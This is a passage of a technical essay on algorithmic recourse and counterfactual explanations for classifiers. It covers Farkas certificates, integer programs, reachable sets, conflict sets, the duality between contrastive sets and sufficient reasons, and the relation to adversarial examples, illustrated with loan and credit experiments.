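
### A proof by addition

To prove that the applicant has no way to get the loan, we write her constraints in the same direction:

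x'1 ≤ 2
x'2 ≤ 2.5
−x'1 − x'2 ≤ −5

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no application satisfies all of them. Her income must also be at least 2, but the proof works without that constraint.

Farkas' lemma says that such a proof always exists when linear constraints have no solution. For any list of constraints Ax ≤ b, exactly one of these is true:

- Some x satisfies the whole list.
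- There are multipliers y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = 0 and b·y = −1.

Each constraint is multiplied by its multiplier before the constraints are added. Here each multiplier is 2, and the sum is the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. A solution and multipliers that give a contradiction can't both exist, because any x that satisfies the constraints also satisfies their weighted sum. One of the two must exist, which is the harder half of the lemma. A solver that finds no solution can therefore return the multipliers, called a Farkas certificate, as proof.

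A decision tree needs one certificate for each leaf of the target class. In the four-leaf tree, leaf A requires savings of at least 3.5 and leaf C requires an income of at least 3. The applicant's limits rule out both, so two short certificates prove that no permitted change flips the decision.

Infeasibility is harder to prove when features must be whole numbers. The leaf that compares bank accounts with credit cards has fractional solutions but no whole-number ones, so its constraints have no Farkas certificate. Once branch and bound has split the problem into branches that have no solutions, even fractional ones, each branch has its own certificate.

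### Searching a grid of actions

Ustun and colleagues built their integer program for linear classifiers partly to get such proofs. For each feature that a person can change, it lists the permitted changes a_j1, a_j2 and so on, with a cost c_jk for each. A 0/1 variable v_jk selects a change, and another, u_j, equals 1 if the feature stays the same. If the classifier accepts when w·x ≥ 0, with its constant included in w, the program is

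minimise Σ c_jk·v_jk
subject to
Σ w_j·a_j ≥ −w·x
a_j = Σ_k a_jk·v_jk for every changeable feature j
u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1 for every changeable feature j
every u_j and v_jk equal to 0 or 1

The first constraint requires the changes to raise the score to the threshold. The others limit the solution to exactly one entry from each feature's list. The costs don't have to be linear, because the program looks them up in a table. In the paper's experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the lowest-cost action or prove that no action meets the constraints.

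A badly chosen grid can make the program infeasible when a solution exists. Suppose the applicant could save another £10,000, but the grid offers only £4,000 and £8,000. The program would find nothing, although £10,000 would get her the loan. Ustun and colleagues show that a grid can't cause this error if it includes both ends of every feature's range. A linear score is highest when each feature is at one end of its range, so if even that combination falls short, so does everything in between. (Their formal statement gives only the obvious direction, that the grid has no solution when the full range has none, but the proof covers both.)

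If the features can move independently, we can also test this quickly without a solver. We set each feature to the end of its permitted range that gives the higher score, then check the result. With income fixed and savings of at most 2.5, the applicant's highest possible sum is 4.5, so she can't reach 5. This test can fail when changing one feature restricts another.

### When a linear classifier gives everyone recourse

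If people can change every feature a classifier uses, and the classifier accepts at least one input, then everyone has recourse, because anyone could change their features to match an accepted input. Ustun and colleagues state this for linear classifiers, but the argument doesn't depend on linearity.

If feature values have no bounds, a linear classifier also gives everyone recourse, even if only one of its features can be changed. For example, a large enough income can make up for any age, but that recourse is of little practical use to an applicant who would need £10 million.

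When all features are bounded, one immutable feature may be enough to deny some people recourse. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three things that applicants can change, deducts two points if they have ever defaulted, and requires three points for approval. Someone who has defaulted can get at most one point. The paper constructs a case in which even the most accurate classifier possible denies recourse to some people.

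A claim that someone has no recourse is only as reliable as the bounds it assumes on each feature. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose bounds for features such as income. The program may then return a drastic change, but its high cost makes it easy to spot, whereas a bound that is too tight could produce a false claim that no change works.

Their first credit experiment used records of 30,000 credit card customers. They assumed that people could change their spending, payments and education, but not their age, marital status or credit history. They trained several logistic regressions with different L1 penalties, where a stronger penalty pushes more weights to zero. The test error barely changed. With weak penalties, everyone the model refused had recourse. Stronger penalties removed changeable features from the model and left some people with no recourse. Among those who still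 had it, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. The model with the lowest test error left some people without recourse, although others that were almost as accurate gave it to everyone.

Infeasibility also shows when a list of a person's options is complete. After finding the smallest change that flips the decision, the method forbids changing that combination of features and solves the program again. When the program becomes infeasible, the list contains the smallest change for every combination that works. In the experiment on credit for young adults, one 28-year-old had one option under the model trained without anyone under 35 and four under the other model.

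### A failed search is not a proof

When DiCE fails, its error message includes "no counterfactuals found for the given configuration" and a suggestion to try other parameters. The person may have no recourse, the search may have missed a permitted change that works, or the software may have a bug. *Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) requires a method to return "yes" only with a permitted change that works, to return "no" only with a proof that none exists, and otherwise to abstain.

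Their own method lists a person's reachable set, which contains every input she could get to by permitted changes, and runs the classifier on all of it. Their small example has 150 past borrowers and two yes-or-no features:

| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Accept |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Accept |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Accept |
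| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

Both features can change from "no" to "yes" but never back. The 42 people in the last row, 15 of whom repaid, can't reach any other row, so they can never get a loan from this classifier.

To build a reachable set, the method uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting input to the set, excludes it from later searches and repeats until the program is infeasible. These sets grow quickly, so the method separates features that don't affect each other. If three independent groups of features have 10 possibilities each, it finds only those 30 and combines them into 1,000 inputs. The sets don't depend on the classifier, so they also work for a neural network, a forest or a later model. If a set is too large to finish, the method can still show that a permitted change flips the decision by finding an accepted input, but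 if it finds none, it abstains.

Sometimes we can show that an applicant has recourse without running the classifier. Suppose her reachable set contains 20 per cent of the people in a dataset who repaid, and the classifier refuses only 15 per cent of all those who repaid. It must then accept at least one of the repayers she could come to resemble, so she has recourse.

Kothari and colleagues tested three credit datasets, after dividing the continuous features into ranges. They used only constraints that nobody would dispute, such as that living at an address for another year makes a person a year older. The percentages below are of the people each model refused:

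| Dataset and model | No permitted change works | DiCE's answer breaks a constraint | DiCE misses a permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 34.4 | 21.0 |
| FICO, XGBoost | 22.3 | 42.1 | 21.1 |
| FICO, random forest | 31.3 | 29.5 | 19.8 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 7.1 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| German credit, random forest | 28.6 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
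| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 34.6 | 4.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 16.5 | 34.7 | 5.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 57.7 | 2.3 |

For XGBoost on the FICO data, DiCE suggested a change to 57.3 per cent of people, but only 15.2 per cent got one they could make. A feasible change that would flip the decision existed for 77.7 per cent, including about half of those who got no suggestion.

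An exact solver can also give wrong answers if it has the wrong constraints. The program by Ustun and colleagues enforced each feature's limits but not the links between features. On the FICO data, it returned an action for 85.9 per cent of the people refused by logistic regression, when only 77.8 per cent had recourse. It failed to find recourse for people who had it only on the German data, in 1.3 per cent of cases. Even that is unexpected, because leaving out constraints should never remove a solution. One possible reason is that the program held age fixed, while the full set of constraints let a person's age rise with her years at an address.

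Simpler constraints make recourse look even more common. When Kothari and colleagues dropped the rules about which features can only rise or only fall, the same program found an action for 99.9 per cent of people. For 95.5 per cent, the action was impossible. (The main text attributes a similar figure to a test that kept those rules, but the detailed results show 85.9 per cent for that test.)

If no change permitted by indisputable constraints flips the decision, none will when we add a person's own limits. But those limits may rule out every change that would otherwise have flipped it. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend audits based on indisputable constraints for finding harmful models, and warn against using them to declare a model safe.

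### Sampling when the set is too large to list

With continuous features, a reachable set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (*Responsiveness Verification*, 2025) sample from it at random and estimate what share of it gets the target decision. If that share is at least 1 per cent, the chance that 299 samples all miss is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5 per cent. So if none of the 299 gets the target decision, we can reject a share of 1 per cent or more at the 5 per cent level.

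Sampling can show that few permitted changes flip the decision, which is weaker than a proof that none does. Suppose the applicant at (2, 2) can save up to another £10,050. The original lender would accept her with savings between 3 and 3.005, which is about 0.5 per cent of the range she can reach. A large sample would correctly show that the share is below 1 per cent, but she could still get the loan.

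Sampling from too large a set of changes can also give a misleading result. If a solver proves that no change in a larger set flips the decision, the same is true of any smaller set inside it. But when only a small share of the changes in the larger set flip the decision, the share in the smaller set could still be high. Cheon and colleagues tested models that detect automated Twitter accounts, whose predictions the account's owner ideally shouldn't be able to change. When they replaced the real constraints with a simpler, looser set, the chosen model seemed impossible to evade. Under the real constraints, owners could change 57.1 per cent of its predictions.

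They also trained models to predict whether 29,400 defendants from New York State would be rearrested within three years of release. The test let defendants clear their criminal records and take part in more programmes, but held their age and other personal features fixed. For 5,084 people, no permitted change flipped the prediction. The paper gives this as 17.3 per cent of those predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3 per cent of all the defendants, so the share among those predicted to reoffend is probably higher.

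### One proof for a whole group

Testing the people in a dataset doesn't prove anything about the next applicant. A Farkas certificate can cover many people at once, because the same multipliers often work for all of them. If nobody's income can change and savings can't exceed 2.5, then adding the constraints for a person with income x1 gives 0 ≤ x1 − 2.5. This is false whenever x1 is below 2.5, so one calculation proves that nobody earning less than £25,000 can get the loan.

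Lawless and colleagues turn this into a search for the largest box of inputs in which nobody has recourse. Their program, ReVer, solves for the limits of the box and the multipliers together, which makes some constraints quadratic because they multiply the two. With discrete features, the method may need a certificate for every combination of their values, but they prove that one is enough for many common kinds of constraint. ReVer took under five seconds on average.

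The comparison with testing individuals grouped people who shared the same immutable features. On the FICO data, everyone had recourse in 54.2 per cent of the 155 groups. Testing only the people in the training data gave a figure of 91.6 per cent, because it missed people without recourse in 37.4 per cent of the groups. Testing 100 random inputs from each group reduced this error to 12.3 per cent. On the Twitter data, both approaches made the opposite error. They found no one with recourse in 25 per cent of the groups, when the true figure was 5 per cent.

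The proofs need the classifier but no data about people, so Lawless and colleagues could examine a public risk score for sentencing in Pennsylvania. It has 37 features, and a score below 5 counts as low risk. Even when they let everything except age and sex change, ReVer found two groups that could never count as low risk. Cheon and colleagues report that the score predicts every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his criminal history.

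So far ReVer covers only linear classifiers, and it can take many boxes to describe who lacks recourse. On each of the three main datasets, ReVer found 100 boxes and could have found more.

### What an empty answer means

If a problem is infeasible or unbounded, there is no greatest lower bound, so REASONX's inf operator adds a constraint that nothing satisfies, such as 0 = 1. Every query therefore returns a set of constraints, but the answer is equally empty whether no permitted change flips the decision or the objective can decrease without limit. A user can tell the two cases apart by running the query again without minimising.

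In one example from State and colleagues, the query instance is (1100, 661). One target leaf requires the first feature to be at most 1043.5, and the other requires it to be at most 1004. When they fix that feature at 1100, REASONX prints "No answer". It doesn't identify the constraint responsible, but the user can withdraw constraints and try again.

How often does this happen without any constraints from the user? State and colleagues report the share of 100 test cases per dataset for which the tool gave at least one contrastive rule:

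| Dataset | Global surrogate, fidelity | Global surrogate, answered | Local surrogate, fidelity | Local surrogate, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 0.93 | 0.946 | 1.00 |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.77 | 0.952 | 0.65 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.99 | 0.874 | 1.00 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.92 | 0.994 | 0.96 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.991 | 0.80 |

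For global surrogates, the share of queries that get an answer closely follows the surrogate's fidelity to the original classifier. Each query requires the surrogate tree to give the query instance the same class as the original classifier. If the tree assigns a different class, the instance's values contradict this requirement, and the problem is infeasible before the search for a contrastive instance begins.

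Local surrogates don't follow this pattern. On South German Credit, they agreed with the classifier on 95.2 per cent of inputs but answered only 65 per cent of queries. State and colleagues attribute this to the inputs they generated around each query, which sometimes didn't reach the decision boundary. If the classifier predicts refusal for every generated input, a surrogate tree that always predicts refusal has perfect fidelity but can't produce a contrastive instance. Only the dataset's three continuous features varied in the generated inputs, which left few ways to reach the boundary.

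A high confidence requirement also leaves some queries unanswered. With a surrogate tree of depth three, raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced the share of queries answered with factual rules on the Adult data from 81 to 70 per cent. The share was higher with deeper trees.

### Finding the conflict and repairing it

An applicant who learns that no change works will probably want to know which limits prevent it. The answer is a conflict set, also called an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one of them is removed. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to find one. The deletion filter removes constraints one at a time, and the additive method starts with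 none and adds them.

Take the applicant whose income is fixed at 2 and whose savings can't exceed 2.5, and add the constraint that her age stays at 30. The deletion filter first removes the age constraint. The problem is still infeasible, so the filter leaves that constraint out. Removing the income constraint makes the problem feasible, so the filter puts it back, and the same happens with the savings limit and the lender's rule. Those three form the conflict set.

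A problem can have several conflict sets, and they can differ in size. Suppose the applicant also rules out a raise of more than 20 per cent, so that x'1 ≤ 2.4. With savings of at most 2.5, her sum still can't exceed 4.9, which gives a second conflict set. Allowing her income to change no longer helps by itself, but raising the savings limit does, because that limit is in both sets.

Cheon and colleagues test constraints one at a time to find out why a prediction is fixed. This would miss the two income constraints, because removing either one alone would have no effect. The test can still be informative. For the New York defendants, letting age at release or a record of drug abuse change had the largest effects, which suggests that the model relied heavily on these features.

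A conflict set can also serve as a contrastive explanation. Lera-Leri and colleagues use conflict sets to explain schedules rather than classifiers. In their example, the shortest possible schedule for a project takes 43 units of time, and a user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The researchers add constraints requiring the activity to finish before then and the project to still take no more than 43 units. The conflict set contains the reasons why no schedule can do both. In most of their tests, the method took less than a minute.

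To repair the problem, we can let the applicant exceed her limits at a price. We allow her income to rise by r1 and her savings limit by r2, then solve

minimise p1·r1 + p2·r2
subject to
x'1 = 2 + r1
x'2 ≤ 2.5 + r2
x'1 + x'2 ≥ 5
r1, r2 ≥ 0

The limits must rise by a total of 0.5. If she considers extra income three times as hard to get as extra savings, then p1 = 3 and p2 = 1, and the easiest repair is to save £5,000 more than she had planned. The limits on features that nobody can change, such as age, cannot be raised.

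If the conflict involves only features like that, the lender has to fix it. In the credit card experiment, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that a person can change it by waiting. Choosing a different model can also help. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest ranked borrowers almost equally well, but 22.3 per cent of the people XGBoost refused had no recourse, compared with 31.3 per cent for the random forest.

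## Fewest features instead of shortest distance

Every minimum so far has depended on a distance function, which requires someone to decide how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another. Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic can avoid that decision. They look for a set of features where changing those features alone can change the classifier's decision, but changing only some of them can't. How far the features move doesn't matter. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) allows them to take "some arbitrary value from their domain".

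This literature calls the set itself a contrastive explanation. It contains features but no values, so "contrastive set" is a clearer name for it.

### Two kinds of minimality

Suppose a lender now also asks how long applicants have been in their job. It accepts anyone with at least £25,000 of both income and savings, and anyone who has been in the same job for ten years or more. The applicant at (2, 2) started her job a year ago, so the lender refuses her. She has two contrastive sets:

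- {years}, because ten years in the job would get her the loan
- {income, savings}, because raising both to £25,000 would get her the loan, but raising only one wouldn't.

The set {income, years} doesn't qualify, since a change in years is enough without any change in income.

Both of her contrastive sets are subset-minimal, meaning neither still works if we remove any feature. Only {years} also has the fewest features, and so the lowest L0 count. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a set with the fewest features is always subset-minimal, but the reverse isn't true.

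Counting features favours staying in her job for nine more years, until year ten, but L1 distance favours raising her income and savings by £5,000 each. With money in units of £10,000 and time in years, raising income and savings is a change of 1, and staying in the job is a change of 9. Dividing each feature by its range doesn't reverse the order. If income and savings each range up to £100,000 and years up to 40, the two distances are 0.1 and 0.225.

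Contrastive sets don't depend on units, so a lender would get the same sets whether it recorded income in pounds or pennies. But they do depend on the range of values each feature can take. If a linear classifier's features have no limits, changing any one feature with a nonzero weight can flip the decision, so the contrastive sets only show which weights aren't zero.

Finding a subset-minimal set takes only one solver call per feature. As in the deletion filter for conflict sets, we fix features at their present values one at a time, and free a feature again if the remaining free ones can't flip the decision. For the applicant, fixing years first leads to {income, savings}, and fixing income first leads to {years}. The set we find depends on the order in which we fix the features, so the procedure can miss the smallest one.

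### Sets that hit each other

In this literature, a factual explanation is called a sufficient reason, meaning a subset-minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The applicant's refusal has two. One is {years, income}, because with one year in the job and her present income, the lender would refuse her whatever her savings. The other is {years, savings}.

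Each sufficient reason shares a feature with each contrastive set. A hitting set of a list of sets is a set that shares a member with every set on the list. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa.

To see why, suppose we fix a group of features that misses some contrastive set entirely. The features in that set are all still free, so the decision can flip, and the group isn't sufficient. Now suppose the group hits every contrastive set. Any change that flips the decision has to alter every feature in at least one contrastive set, but we have fixed at least one of those features, so the decision can't flip.

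Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems. A sufficient reason is a kind of conflict set, because the decision can't change while the features in the reason all keep their values. A contrastive set is a minimal group of features such that letting them change removes every conflict. The duality holds only if a change to any other class counts. If the lender also referred some applicants to a loan officer, a sufficient reason for refusal would have to rule out referrals as well as loans, but a list of the changes that lead to a loan would omit those that lead to a referral.

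This means that a feature which can flip the decision alone, like years, belongs to every sufficient reason. It also means that a feature appears in some contrastive set exactly when it appears in some sufficient reason (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). An auditor can therefore check whether race belongs to any minimal explanation of the decision by using a complete list of either the contrastive sets or the sufficient reasons, but not by using a single contrastive instance.

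The duality also provides a way to make the complete list. A solver proposes which features to free and which to fix, and a second check finds out whether the free ones can flip the decision. For the applicant, it might go like this:

1. Free everything. The decision can flip, and shrinking the free features gives {years}. From now on, years must stay fixed.
2. Free income and savings. The decision can flip, and neither can be dropped, so {income, savings} is a contrastive set. From now on, at least one of them must stay fixed.
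3. Free savings only. The decision can't flip, so the fixed features, {years, income}, are a sufficient reason. From now on, at least one of those must be free.
4. Free income only. The decision can't flip, which gives {years, savings}.

No remaining proposal meets all these conditions, so both lists are complete.

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every contrastive set and every sufficient reason for nearly 18,000 cases from six datasets, using XGBoost models with 50 trees per class. Contrastive sets averaged 1.4 to 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, while sufficient reasons averaged 1.9 to 7.5. Each explanation was easy to read, but a single case could have many. On the German credit data, the average person had 67 contrastive sets and 59 sufficient reasons.

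Another experiment used a model trained to tell real images of handwritten digits from fake ones generated by a neural network. Many single pixels near the edge of the image were contrastive sets by themselves. The fake images often had a few grey pixels there and the real ones rarely did, so the model had learned to detect a flaw in the generator's output.

For decision trees with 0/1 features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that we can list all the contrastive sets in polynomial time. Each leaf of the other class gives the set of features that would have to change to reach it, and we keep the sets that don't contain a smaller one. The smallest contrastive set is then easy to pick out. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a tree, according to results collected by Bassan, Huang and Katz, and is harder still for neural networks.

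### What has to stay the same

An applicant can't learn from a contrastive set what values to aim for, or from a contrastive instance which of her other features matter. If another applicant earns £30,000, has £20,000 in savings and is also in the first year of a job, the instance (3, 2.5, 1) would get her the loan, but she can't tell from it whether she could change jobs in the meantime.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, combine the two kinds of explanation to answer this. They first find a contrastive set, here {savings}, and an instance in which changing the features in that set flips the decision. Then they find a sufficient reason for the new decision, here {savings, income}, that includes the changed features. The advice is to raise her savings to £25,000 and keep her income the same. Her time in the job makes no difference.

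They compared the cost of this with the cost of listing all the nearest contrastive instances, where "nearest" means the fewest changed features. The test covered 3,755 predictions by XGBoost models on 21 datasets:

| Computed for each prediction | Mean time (seconds) | Median time (seconds) | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contrastive set | 0.78 | 0.18 | 1 feature |
| One sufficient reason | 1.53 | 0.27 | 8 features |
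| Contrastive set with its guarantee | 2.10 | 0.50 | 1 feature changed, 7 kept |
| All nearest instances | at least 51.87 | 2.17 | 19 instances |

The last row is a lower bound because 428 of the runs reached the five-minute limit. Among those that finished, one prediction had 17,697 nearest instances.

The guarantee was less useful for neural networks. On average, just 17 per cent of the features were free to vary, compared with 58 per cent for XGBoost, and in 22 per cent of cases the guarantee covered nothing beyond the single instance. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the method took only 0.31 seconds on average.

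A subset-minimal set of features isn't always the smallest possible set. In the experiment, DiCE flipped the decision with fewer changed features in about 13 per cent of the XGBoost cases and 20 per cent of the neural network cases.

### Adding a limit on distance

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the definition by features but rules out drastic changes by considering only inputs within a chosen distance ε of the query instance. A set of features is then contrastive only if changing them can flip the decision within ε. A sufficient reason only has to guarantee the decision within ε, and the duality between the two still holds.

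For the applicant with one year in her job, the explanations under L1 depend on ε as follows:

| Limit ε | Contrastive sets | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | The empty set |
| From 1 to just under 9 | {income, savings} | {income}, {savings} |
| 9 or more | {years}, {income, savings} | {years, income}, {years, savings} |

In the first row, no input within the limit gets the loan, so nothing has to be fixed to guarantee a refusal. When ε equals the minimum distance, the only changes left are those that lead to a nearest contrastive instance. When ε is large enough, the definition is the same as the original one.

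The limit also makes it possible to use robustness checkers for neural networks, which look for adversarial examples by checking whether any input within ε gets a different class. A checker that can hold some features fixed is enough to find a contrastive set.

Earlier work on neural networks had no such limit. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) looked for small sufficient reasons in networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and used contrastive sets to bound how far their answers could be from the smallest. In the loan example, any sufficient reason must contain years and at least one of income and savings, so it has at least two features. Bassan and Katz calculated the same kind of bound from all the contrastive sets of one or two features they could find. After an hour, the sufficient reasons were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size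 for images of digits, and 1.19 times for images of clothing.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested five networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. Their method uses binary search to find the next pixel that has to be in the contrastive set, and runs many checks in parallel. On 30 processors, its average time to find one set ranged from 18 seconds to 16 minutes. Binary search without the parallel checks never finished within four hours on three of the networks.

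On the other two networks, the ordinary search ran out of time in 20 and 35 per cent of cases. When it did finish, it was about as fast as the new method, averaging 611 seconds against 588 on one network and 75 against 91 on the other. It was also a weak baseline, since it made 1,235 checks on average on the first of these networks, where testing the 784 pixels one by one would have needed only about 784.

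The contrastive sets were large, averaging 572 of the 784 pixels for the network that took longest. Many pixels had to change together because the L∞ limit allowed each one to change by at most 0.15. Without a limit, changing one pixel may be enough, but it might have to go from black to white. A tight limit keeps every change small but makes the list of changed pixels longer, and a long list is of little use to a reader.

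Another problem is that on larger networks the checker often runs out of time without an answer. The usual procedure for sufficient reasons keeps any feature that the checker couldn't rule out, so the explanation grows to include features that may be irrelevant. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) puts the undecided features in a separate group of unknowns. On a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the usual explanation for one handwritten digit covered a large part of the image. The pixels for which the checker had found a flip covered only a small part, and they showed a recognisable change in the shape of the digit.

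### Minimal reasons and minimal changes

So far, the reason for the actual decision and the change that would reverse it have been separate explanations. Geibinger and colleagues combine them in a form that makes them easy to compare, with three parts: what is particular to the actual case, what is particular to the alternative, and what the two have in common. They then show that it matters whether we minimize the length of the reasons or the number of changes.

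Their example is a classifier that labels a seabird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels the bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. One bird has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, but it is large and has no grey wing. The question is why the classifier labels this bird a pelican and not a seagull.

The minimal change alters two features. If the bird were small and had no pouch, it would be a seagull, because it already has a white body and webbed feet. But a full explanation of why that bird is a seagull has to cite all four features. A small bird with no pouch and a grey wing is a seagull because of those three features alone. The definition based on minimal reasons therefore picks the second bird, even though this changes three features of the actual bird instead of two.

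Shorter reasons are more useful to someone who wants to know what makes something a seagull, but a loan applicant is better served by fewer changes, because she starts with the features she has and a shorter description of someone else doesn't help her. Geibinger and colleagues prove that when the instance is fully specified and any other class is acceptable, their minimal change alters a contrastive set of the smallest possible size.

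Explanations under both definitions are hard to compute in general. Even in simplified versions, where the description of the instance may leave features out and every part of the answer is a plain list of feature values, the two problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Such problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Geibinger and colleagues leave the complexity of the full versions open.

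They tried a prototype on three small decision trees, and both definitions changed the same features each time. The answers based on reasons were shorter because they left out features that didn't matter. In one case, the tree classified an iris as versicolor because its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. With wider petals, it would have been virginica. (The paper's text attributes the switch to longer petals, but its own results change the width, and by its formulas this flower would still be versicolor if only the petal length went above 4.75 cm.)

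## Whether the nearest contrastive instance explains the decision

A change can be provably the smallest one that flips a decision and still explain very little. This often happens with image classifiers. The same search that finds a loan applicant needs another £10,000 in savings can be run on a photograph, where it often changes thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. The classifier then gives the photograph a different label with high confidence, and nobody looking at the two pictures can tell why.

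### Adversarial examples

Researchers have studied such images since 2014 and call them adversarial examples. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that finding one is the same optimisation problem as finding a minimal contrastive explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had acknowledged in 2017. It is puzzling that the same calculation explains a loan refusal but makes an image classifier look inexplicable.

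In a linear classifier, changes too small to see can add up to a different decision. Suppose the classifier's features are 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an image's score is 5 points short of another class. Moving every pixel by 0.005 in the right direction adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 5 points. The result is the nearest contrastive instance under L∞, and to a person it looks the same as the original. Under L1, it is as close to the original as an image in which 50 pixels change from black to white or white to black. If the weights differ in size, L1 favours changing the few pixels with the largest weights.

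Wachter and colleagues relied on this difference in their first reply. They said that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which spread a change over many variables, and that a distance favouring changes to few variables would give better explanations. Browne and Swift answered with experiments by Su and colleagues, in which changing one pixel was enough to move most images into at least one other class. The changed pixel was easy to see, but it was no better as an explanation than a change spread over many pixels.

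The second reply was that a doctored image is not a possible world, because it lies outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying, since people manipulate images all the time. Some adversarial images also fool a classifier even after being printed and then photographed with a poor camera.

They answer that the features have to mean something to the person reading the explanation, as income and exam scores do but the redness of one pixel doesn't. They imagine explaining decisions by a network's internal units instead. For example, the network would have labelled a building "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In 2020, few units seemed to have such a clear meaning.

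Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two concepts by their relation to the true label and by how much tolerance each allows in the distance from the original input. The first criterion is easy to apply to a picture of a cat. It still shows a cat after an invisible change, so the new label is a mistake. The new label of a contrastive instance can be correct, because an applicant with £10,000 more in savings may really be more likely to repay. But with loans we can rarely check, because the applicant in the contrastive instance doesn't exist and we can't observe whether she would have repaid.

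Methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap, as do the definitions. Pawelczyk and colleagues identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive upper limits on how far apart their answers can be.

Meaningful features don't guarantee a meaningful change either. In *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) study overfitted models, which have learned the noise in their training data along with the pattern. The boundary of such a model winds tightly around individual cases, so it is closer to them on average. They measure this closeness by the chance that a random change of limited size flips the decision. For example, with two features and a straight boundary, a change of length 1 in a random direction flips the decision a third of the time if the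 boundary is 0.5 away, and nearly half the time if it is 0.1 away. In their experiments, the chance rose with overfitting.

A short distance may therefore mean either that the applicant almost qualified or that the model has a quirk near her record. In both cases, the stated change would have flipped the decision. An auditor would want to know about a quirk, but the applicant would be unwise to plan around it.

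### Keeping to plausible inputs

The usual remedy is to accept only contrastive instances that resemble real cases. Artelt and colleagues describe a version with one extra constraint:

minimise d(x, x')
subject to f(x') = c and p_c(x') ≥ δ

p_c is an estimate of the density of real target-class cases around a point, and δ is the lowest density allowed. If the estimate is a mixture of Gaussians, an approximation turns the density constraint into a set of convex quadratic constraints, which standard solvers can handle.

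Suppose the original lender's accepted applicants cluster around (4, 4), thinning out equally in all directions, and δ allows only points within a distance of 1.5 from that centre. The nearest accepted input to (2, 2) under L2 is (2.5, 2.5), at distance 0.71, but the nearest one that δ allows is about (2.94, 2.94), at distance 1.33. The applicant hears that she needs about £9,400 more of both income and savings, although £5,000 more of each would get her the loan.

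The distance the constraint adds depends on the data. The strictest version allows only real cases, and for Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's handwritten digits, the squared distance to the nearest one was about 85 times the minimum. In a milder comparison, Leofante and Potyka (*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, 2023) took real cases from the other class and moved each one straight towards the query instance until it was about to lose the new label. Without this move, the average L1 distance was 22 per cent longer on a diabetes dataset, 40 per cent on one about air pollution and 31 per cent on one about online news. These figures understate the full distance the constraint adds, because the moved points were not the nearest ones overall.

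Requiring the contrastive instance to resemble real cases also limits what it shows. A rejected loan applicant learns only that no closer input resembling the lender's usual customers would have been approved. Someone checking the classifier for flaws may not want this constraint, since many flaws occur where there are few real cases.

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* measures closeness to the boundary and support from real cases separately. In its experiments, a pretrained network turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a linear classifier uses to make the decision. Support is the distance from the query instance to its 20th-nearest neighbour in the runner-up class. The search for a flip can end among real cases of the new class, in a sparsely populated region, or without a flip.

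Distance to the boundary was a much better predictor of whether a search would succeed than the model's accuracy was, and adding support improved the predictions further. Support can also guide the search. For two handwritten digits on which the plain search failed, a search with a pull towards real cases of the target class succeeded. One of them, an 8 that had to become a 3, ended up at a distance of 6.06 from examples of 3s, compared with 11.32 for the failed search. Two digits are not much evidence, and the second search also used a different step size and search radius, which may explain part of the improvement. The result of such a search is also an embedding, which people can't read, so the researchers had to look up the nearest training image to show where the search ended.

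### Similar people, different answers

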